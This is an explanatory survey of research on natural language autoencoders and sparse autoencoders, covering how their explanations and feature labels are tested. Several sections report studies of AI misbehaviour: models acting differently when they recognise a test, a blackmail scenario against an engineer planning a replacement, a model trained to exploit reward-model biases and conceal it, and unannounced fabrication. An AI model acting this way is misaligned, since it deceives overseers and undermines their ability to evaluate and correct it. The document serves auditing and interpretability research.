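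The method did less well on broader changes. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, which can make a model behave badly in general. An automated agent that used the explanations to work out what the training had done scored an average of 2.67 out of 5. The Activation Difference Lens, which combines the logit lens with other techniques and needs no training, scored 3.55. An agent that could only chat with the models scored 1.80. Most of the NLA's explanations opened with a remark about genre and format, and the agent took these remarks for the main finding. The warm-start prompt includes a request for such remarks.

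Differences are also unlike anything in the verbalizer's training, because subtraction removes the part that all of a model's activations share. Rescaling hides their size, so the verbalizer receives small and large differences at the same strength. To adapt the verbalizer, Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning on differences and analogies, with a reward bonus whenever an explanation named the right word. On seven models kept out of training, the share of explanations that named the secret word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. The bonus requires knowing the training models' secret words, so this version is not fully unsupervised.

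## How far the words of a natural language autoencoder can be trusted

Training rewards an NLA for explanations that let the reconstructor recover the activation, so researchers need to test separately whether the explanations are true. Some claims in an explanation can be true while others are false. A claim may be about the input ("the passage concerns Korean history"), the activation ("the activation encodes a king's name"), or what the model does with the activation ("the model plans to end the line with this word"). *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, whether or not it describes the model's later computation. Most tests check claims about the input because anyone with the text can verify them, but auditors are usually more interested in what the model is doing.

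### Tasks with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tasks around facts that the activation ought to encode. A language model acting as grader had to recover the fact from the explanation. In one task, the grader classified the source text. In another, the activation came from a series of about 30 multiple-choice questions. A symbol always marked the right option or always marked a wrong one, and the grader had to work out which.

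The NLAs for three Claude models improved on all five tasks during training, but some gains were small. On classification, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on every task. The tasks therefore measure whether an NLA improves with training, not whether it reveals anything a reader of the original text would miss.

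*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They scored 79 to 86 per cent on classification and 97 to 99 per cent on picking a text's true continuation from ten candidates, close to the scores for Claude.

Lek and colleagues also used pairs of texts with nearly the same words, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model answered a question about one of the texts, such as who lent the book, once with that text's explanation and once with the other text's. In natural language autoencoders that the researchers trained themselves, the right explanation initially made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other explanation did. After a few hundred training updates, this rose to about 3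 to 11 times. The explanations therefore contain specific information as well as the general topic.

### Tests for hidden codes

The reconstructor might use words in a way that a human reader wouldn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the reconstructor's FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

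*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result for a released NLA based on Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrasing an explanation worsened the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as much as replacing it with an explanation from another conversation. The model that wrote the paraphrases belongs to the same family as the NLA, so it isn't a fully independent reader.

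Two other rewrites of the explanation substantially lowered the FVE in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test. One removed contradictions, and the other compressed the explanation to two or three sentences. The researchers consider the loss unsurprising because both rewrites discard information. But the loss from removing contradictions suggests that the reconstructor uses claims that can't all be true.

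An example from Lek and colleagues shows how that might work. The source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation contains the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but together they may help the reconstructor find the region of activations for full names that end roughly like "Grizzell". A paraphrase would keep the three names, so a paraphrasing test can't detect this use of false details.

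### False details and truer themes

A confabulation is a specific claim in an explanation that is false of the input or the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied claims about the input by running the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each explanation and judged whether the text supported them. The results suggest some rules of thumb:

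- Claims about themes were more often true than claims about names, quotations and other details. An explanation might correctly identify the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but name a source that the text doesn't mention.
- Even the false claims usually had some connection to the text.
- Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by comparing the explanation for a text's final token with those for the tokens just before it.
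- Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This pattern was too noisy to settle whether an individual claim was true.

A verbalizer can repeat the same mistake across neighbouring activations because they have much in common, so repetition doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. Agreement with another method is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the explanations, but they were often broader than the claims, so they can confirm a theme more easily than a detail.

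The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought training might reduce false claims, since true claims help reconstruction more than false ones.

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation got worse as reconstruction improved. They measured confabulation by having a language model label each claim as supported by the source text, contradicted by it or unsupported. The table shows the share of contradicted or unsupported claims for Anthropic's released NLAs, Lek and colleagues' standard NLAs, and a variant they call Flow-NLA.

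| Model | Released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

These percentages include claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so they are not rates of proven falsehood. The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain why one found a flat rate and the other a rising one. Neither group found that better reconstruction makes the claims more accurate.

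Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Suppose four activations are equally likely: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The correct explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the remaining two point in opposite directions, so their mean is still (0, 0). For activations of length 1, the lowest expected loss is 2 − 2‖*μ*‖, where *μ* is the mean of the activations that fit the explanation. Here it is 2 with or without the explanation, so the loss doesn't reward the verbalizer for a true and useful statement.

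Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify (1, 0) as the original, and the verbalizer is rewarded for supplying that word. Flow-NLA was about as informative on average as standard training and made fewer unsupported claims, but 61 to 73 per cent of its claims still lacked support or contradicted the source. The reward is still computed without checking claims against the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can reinforce unsupported wording.

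### Editing an explanation to change an answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the content of an explanation has anything to do with what the model does. They edited an explanation and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. The difference between the two, Δ, gave them a direction in which to push the model's own activation *h*:

new activation = *h* + α · ‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

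The number α sets the strength of the push.

In their first experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, and applied the resulting push at that one token. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd or partly incoherent.

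This is evidence that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme. However, the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the push may only have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A more precise test, replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

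The second experiment avoids the problem of the repeated word. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The explanations did mention it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the token that closes the formula. They averaged the resulting difference over five explanations and applied it at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push, and it always answered with a number.

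The edit contains neither a new number nor an instruction to choose an odd one. It can change the answer in the predicted direction only if the model combines the altered information about the reward with the rest of the prompt. This gives stronger evidence than the rhyme example did that the explanation had identified something the model uses to choose.

The push towards "penalty" might instead have worked by making the model more cautious, and therefore more likely to give an odd number, as the user had asked. Random pushes don't control for this. Applying the "penalty" push to a prompt with no reward for even numbers would be a better check. The behaviour is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment doesn't appear to be replicable on the public version of the model.

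### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release. If a model can recognise a test, it may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests when its written output didn't show it.

For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an explanation for each. A grader marked the model as aware of being tested if at least one of the transcript's explanations referred to a test or benchmark. The grader agreed with human ratings on 97 per cent of 186 explanations.

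The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. For comparison, the grader flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts from real use inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then made evaluation prompts more realistic, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they rewrote, though several differences were within the margin of error. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly.

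The results are better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model recognises one. A transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 explanations does, so a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would produce false alarms in about 5 per cent of transcripts, if its errors were independent. With only 50 coding transcripts, the observed rate of 4 per cent is also compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 per cent.

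The method can also miss awareness of being tested that the model states openly. In an evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it, this awareness appeared more often in the written responses than in the explanations. The 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the short passage in which the model mentioned a test, and even explanations of tokens next to such a passage didn't reflect it.

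Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the experiments detect a state that differs between tests and ordinary use, but question whether that state is a belief about being tested. An activation that encoded only the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would respond the same way to these manipulations.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

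For a more practical test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

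The investigator, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use various tools. It succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its odd behaviour exploited documented flaws in reward models. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found an explanation that linked this to known reward-model biases. SAEs didn't reliably help, whichever other tools the agent had. They revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not their common cause.

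The setup favoured the NLA. Both tools were trained on generic data without the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. The SAE did not start with this information, and in earlier work agents did succeed with an SAE trained on the altered model's own data. The NLA's explanations might draw partly on information in the verbalizer's weights, not only on the activation. One way to check would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5.

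The explanations also depended on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a layer two thirds of the way through, the explanations often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. The ranking of tools can also change with the task. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested NLAs on detecting the broad misbehaviour that fine-tuning can cause. The NLAs beat a baseline that doesn't look inside the model, but not the best methods for comparing two models.

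### Smaller auditing tasks and longer training

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on auditing tasks that have checkable answers and don't depend on one specially trained model. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained each version of the NLA three times from different random seeds.

One group of tasks concerns information that the model may have but doesn't report well when asked. The NLA reads activations from blog posts, old books or English essays, and a judge uses the explanations to infer the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. Bazzani and Mossing removed texts that gave away the answer. They also asked Qwen3-8B itself to name each attribute, wording the question 32 ways. For almost every wording, it did better reading the NLA's explanations than reading the original text.

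This result goes beyond those on Anthropic's five tasks because this reader was more accurate from the explanations than from the text. But the verbalizer is a trained language model, so it may have inferred the author's age from clues in the activation even if Qwen3-8B had not. The advantage also depends on a weak reader, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with the explanations.

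In another task, a judge has to determine why the model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B receives 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it chooses the marked option but answers correctly without the mark, the mark misled it. If it gives the same wrong answer with or without the mark, the mark made no difference. The judge must tell the two cases apart from the explanation at the last mark, with 48 labelled explanations as examples. This requires information about what the model would have done without that mark, whereas the similar task in Anthropic's set is only to determine whether the marks are correct, which is a fact about the text.

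In the last auditing task, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it couldn't complete because information was missing. They kept the cases where the model made something up without saying so, and checked whether the explanations indicated a fabrication. Some did, with phrases such as "mock license records". Honest transcripts produced false alarms about 1 per cent of the time, but the results varied so much between seeds that they didn't use this task to compare NLAs.

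They also measured the accuracy of claims about the text and whether the explanations revealed a secret word, a concept artificially added to the activations or a plausible method for solving a maths problem. They then tried four changes to the NLA:

- The verbalizer receives activations from layers 8 to 35 instead of only layer 24. This helped it detect some secret words and artificially added concepts that were clearer in earlier layers.
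- It also receives a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. This improved its results on the period of old books and made little difference elsewhere.
- In a short final stage of training, Opus 4.8 rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, although the NLA became less sensitive to added concepts.
- For long transcripts, the verbalizer can read an average over as many as 256 tokens. This saves computation and suits information that many tokens share, such as a long fabrication. It works badly for a secret word that is clear at only one token.

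The first three changes combined beat the standard NLA on most tasks, but not on the blogger's age or the influence of the hint. The reward for accuracy also had to be applied only briefly, because when Bazzani and Mossing used it throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, it wrote of an "academic event or presentation announcement" where the standard NLA had invented a student organisation at a named university.

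Their most important finding for auditors is that longer training doesn't always help. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training iterations. After that, the NLA kept getting better at revealing secret words and added concepts, but got worse at identifying the period of a book and the method behind a maths answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explanations have limited space, so details that help reconstruction may crowd out details more useful to an auditor. A researcher who chose the version with the highest FVE could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

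Reconstruction can improve without a better explanation. In another of their experiments, they gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and the longest passage it copied from the text grew from an average of 2.8 tokens to 11.2. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. Much of a high FVE can therefore come from quotation, though in this case the copying didn't noticeably lower the final auditing scores.

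### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong kind of test for an explanation. They imagine a natural language autoencoder that describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the reconstruction score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

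The identifying clause picks out the activation, and the characterizing clause describes its role in the model. An intervention can test a characterizing clause because the clause predicts what changing the activation will do. One standard for such tests is an earlier experiment in which a Claude model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The replacement probably would not have had this effect if the Texas feature had played some other role.

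Denamganaï tested a related idea by having the reconstructor turn different explanations into activations and measuring which came closest to the original activation. The NLA's explanation came closer than explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it came closer than a copy with one claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is barely distinguishable from chance.

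The experiment assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true, which is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found 92.6 per cent of claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to be unsupported or contradicted. Some of Denamganaï's pairs may therefore compare one false claim with another, in which case there is no reason to expect a better reconstruction from the original. The result doesn't conflict with Lek and colleagues' finding that explanations distinguish Alice lending a book from Bob lending one. An explanation can contain the right detail even if the reconstruction score is a poor guide to which details are right.

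The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on reconstruction alone, but also check explanations in ways that don't involve the reconstructor. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations had referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they later found such examples. In another case, the model gave the correct answer, 491, even though a rigged calculator had returned 492. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features contribute to an output, supported this.

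The edit from "reward" to "penalty" goes further, because it turns an explanation's wording into a prediction about the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge the result but point out that the evidence comes from the change in the answers, not the reconstruction score. They propose making such tests routine. An auditor would edit a characterizing clause and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the clause remains unverified. If it does, the auditor can push the model in the new direction and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

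Such a test can show that an activation affects behaviour without showing that the NLA has described it correctly. Šekrst and Geld argue that the activation in the reward experiment might encode a belief about the reward, the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, and that all three could respond to the push in the same way. Independent evidence is also hardest to get where auditors need it most, in models that may have developed a hidden objective on their own. Researchers can check for an objective they planted themselves, but in these models they don't know the correct answer.

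Šekrst and Geld recommend treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for claims about the model's processing. That may be too strict, since many claims about processing are broad, and broad claims about the text are more reliable than details. The successful case studies don't supply an error rate for claims about processing, because they don't show how often a plausible explanation led to no finding. Tests of what a model would do under different conditions come closer to supplying one, and their results are discouraging. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In Bazzani and Mossing's own test of misleading hints, neither longer training nor a better NLA recipe improved the results after the first 100 iterations. They suggest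 that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

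## Testing a feature's name, and whether the network uses the feature

A language model writes SAE labels, just as it writes the explanations of a natural language autoencoder, so fluent wording is not evidence that either is accurate. Researchers routinely check a label by giving a second language model only the label and testing how well it predicts where the feature is active. They need separate evidence to tell whether the network uses the feature.

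### From simulation to detection

The check goes back to 2023, when Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain individual neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token of a passage. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so predictions with the right pattern score well even if their overall scale is wrong.

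Predicting every token is expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, note that researchers therefore tend to test a label on a few passages, many of them chosen because the feature is especially active there. They argue that a good label should instead separate the passages on which a feature is active from those on which it isn't. Two of their cheaper scores are now standard:

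- For detection, a language model acting as judge reads the label and some passages, and decides on which passages the feature is active.
- For fuzzing, each passage has certain tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places.

The fuzzing and detection scores can disagree. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the", but only in contracts, and its label is "the word 'the'". The judge will recognise correctly marked tokens, so the fuzzing score will be high. But nearly every English passage contains "the", so detection will produce many false alarms. Paulo and colleagues also tried a surprisal score, which works much like dataset featurization. It measures whether the label helps a language model more in predicting active passages than inactive ones. Of their scores, it agreed least with the others.

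A feature's label depends on which examples the labeling model receives. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label each feature from 40 passages of 32 tokens, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. Labels based only on the passages that activated the feature most strongly were often concise but too narrow. When the passages covered the whole range from weak to strong activation, the labels were sometimes too broad to mean much.

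### A high score for a label that is usually wrong

A broad label can get a high detection score. In an invented example, a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 passages. Its label fits 300 passages, and the feature is active on 90 of these.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Label doesn't fit | 10 | 9,690 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

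The label fits 90 per cent of the passages on which the feature is active (recall), but the feature is active on only 30 per cent of the passages that the label fits (precision).

Suppose a researcher tests the label on 50 active and 50 inactive passages, and the judge applies it perfectly. The judge should find about 45 of the active passages. The label fits only 2.1 per cent of the inactive ones, so the judge should wrongly mark about one of them as active. The expected accuracy is the average of 90 and 97.9 per cent, or about 94 per cent. Accuracy is high despite the label's low precision because active passages are fifty times as common in the test as they really are.

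The same test gives narrow labels much lower scores. A label that fitted only 50 passages, all of them active, would score 75 per cent despite its perfect precision. A researcher choosing by score would prefer the label that is wrong 70 per cent of the time. This could also explain why the label "stop" scored well for Gao and colleagues' "don't stop" feature.

Researchers currently use balanced tests like this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) scores each label by the judge's accuracy on 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls the label score in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, the judge's "average precision", but the formula it gives is plain accuracy.

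Accuracy is still misleading when passages are sampled at their natural frequency. The label in the example is right about 97.8 per cent of the 10,000 passages, but a label that fitted none of them would be right about 99 per cent. Recall and precision have to be measured separately, and the balanced test produces too few false alarms to estimate precision. After correcting for how rare the feature is, one false alarm in 50 implies a precision of 31 per cent, two imply 19 per cent, and none, which happens about a third of the time, implies 100 per cent. Collecting passages that fit the label and counting how many activate the feature gives a better estimate of precision. In the example, about 15 of 50 such passages would activate it.

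### How much the scores depend on the test

Label scores also vary with details that have little to do with the feature. To measure this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) scored about 250 SAE features in each experiment, using the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection the passages came from, the random draw of active passages, the model that wrote the label, or the label's wording. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they tested purity, which measures whether a feature's high activations are confined to passages that fit the label.

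The table shows the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. A value near 0 means a feature's score in one run doesn't predict its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues regard anything under 0.5 as poor.

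| What changed | Simulation: Pythia / Apertus | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

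Rewording a feature's label changes its simulation and detection scores little, as one would hope, but makes its fuzzing score unstable. Drawing new passages from the same collection makes all of a feature's scores unstable. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would, or less. Averages over all features were much steadier. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections.

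Some of this instability may come from the design. If all the features had nearly the same true score, small errors would push the intraclass correlation towards zero. Each collection also had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, so a rare feature would be active in few of them. And a feature for program code may actually have a different meaning, or none, in Wikipedia articles. Even so, a feature's score from a single draw of passages is weak evidence for its label. Comparisons between types of SAE are also unreliable. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of passages accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent.

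### Structure in the data and structure in the network

Even a perfectly labeled feature may describe a pattern in the data that the network doesn't use. SAEs and similar methods find patterns in a layer's activations. Activations are transformed inputs, so they preserve many of the data's patterns, whether or not later layers use those patterns.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the point (*x*, *y*) always lies on a complicated curve in the training data, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its activations still lie on a curve, and an SAE could divide this curve into short segments, with one dictionary entry for each. Researchers might label every segment correctly, even though nothing in the network's computation corresponds to a segment.

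Sparsity can also favour the wrong breakdown. For example, a network might represent red and blue squares and circles, with later layers that read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four entries could have one for each colour and one for each shape, so that each object activates two entries. It could instead have one for each combination of colour and shape, so that each object activates only one. Training for sparsity favours the second option, so the SAE finds "red square" in a network that uses "red" and "square" separately.

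In other cases, a direction matters only because of the weights that read it. Ten neurons might each respond differently to a number *x*, so that one weighted sum of their activations approximates *x*². If the next layer reads only that sum, only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters, and nothing in the activations distinguishes it from the others.

One reply is that a breakdown can be useful even if it isn't the one the network uses. Entries for "red square" and "red circle" still show that the network represents red things, and a researcher can add up their effects to get the effect of "red". But a similar defence would justify stopping at single neurons, since they describe the layer completely and every direction is a weighted sum of them. A decomposition is meant to find which combinations of neurons matter to later layers.

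Sparsity doesn't always favour compounds. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, a code with separate entries for colours and shapes needs six active entries, while a code with an entry for every pairing needs nine. An SAE would then separate colour from shape because that code is sparser, even if the network worked with the pairings.

Another option is to use information from more than one layer. A transcoder, for example, learns sparse features that predict a block's output from its input, so the block's computation influences which features the transcoder finds. This might help with *x*², but not necessarily with the curve. If the block only rotates the points, the curve is in both its input and output, and the transcoder can learn the same useless segments.

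Many researchers would test whether the network uses a feature by intervening on it. This can rule out features that later layers ignore entirely, but the examples show that an effect alone isn't enough. Removing the entry for one segment of the curve changes *x* and *y*, and therefore the output, although the network doesn't treat the segment as a unit. Changing the "red square" entry alters the colour and the shape that later layers read. Both interventions have an effect even though the SAE's entries don't match the units the network uses.

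### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

A control removes something that a method is supposed to detect and checks whether the results get worse. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) removed the network's training. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the layers that convert between tokens and activations.

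For comparison, they also ran the trained model with random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word had a different embedding each time. They then scored the labels of 100 features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing.

Features from the random networks scored much closer to those from the trained networks than to those from the noise condition, where labels scored near chance. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Detection gave similar results.

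Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already present in language. If an input is a sum of a few directions, it can be written as *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* is a sparse list of strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The result has new directions but the same strengths, so it is as sparse as before. In one untrained network, one feature was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". Such features require only that each word keeps a consistent embedding.

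The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad features still had accurate labels. An average label score doesn't reflect this difference.

The labels from the random networks can be correct, since a direction in an untrained network can track the word "trainers". But the experiment gives reason to doubt that a good average score shows an SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks, and they cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones.

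### SAEs from different random seeds

If a layer had one correct set of features and SAEs could find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed, which determines their initial random weights. They matched the features of one SAE one-to-one with the features of the other. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same matched feature.

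By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 entries for a layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Training SAEs from more seeds raised the share of features with a match only slowly. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in the other eight. Older SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

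Shared features had better label scores on average, but Paulo and Belrose also found good labels for some features that were not shared. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest available match in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the legal feature.

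In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the test compared only directions, not encoder weights, and probably also because the dictionaries were smaller, at 16,384 entries. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

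Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often. The unstable features were also more superficial, with the word "substring" appearing in 38.9 per cent of their labels, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

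Yet the unstable features together occupied a limited region of activation space, and it was largely the same region in every run, so they weren't simply noise. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Each set has three perpendicular directions and spans the whole region, but no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the SAEs share no features under the 0.7 rule.

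If SAEs trained with different seeds disagree, the choice of directions is partly arbitrary, but the region may still be meaningful. Agreement is limited evidence that the network uses a feature, because all the SAEs train on the same data. If the data lie on a curve that the network doesn't use, every SAE may still find it.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features. The other three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

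The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns. A frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

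The soft-frozen version came close to the ordinary SAEs or matched them. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary SAEs, and its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. Another test measured whether changing selected entries could alter one fact without altering others, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French. On this test of causal editing, the soft-frozen version scored up to 0.78, and the ordinary SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74.

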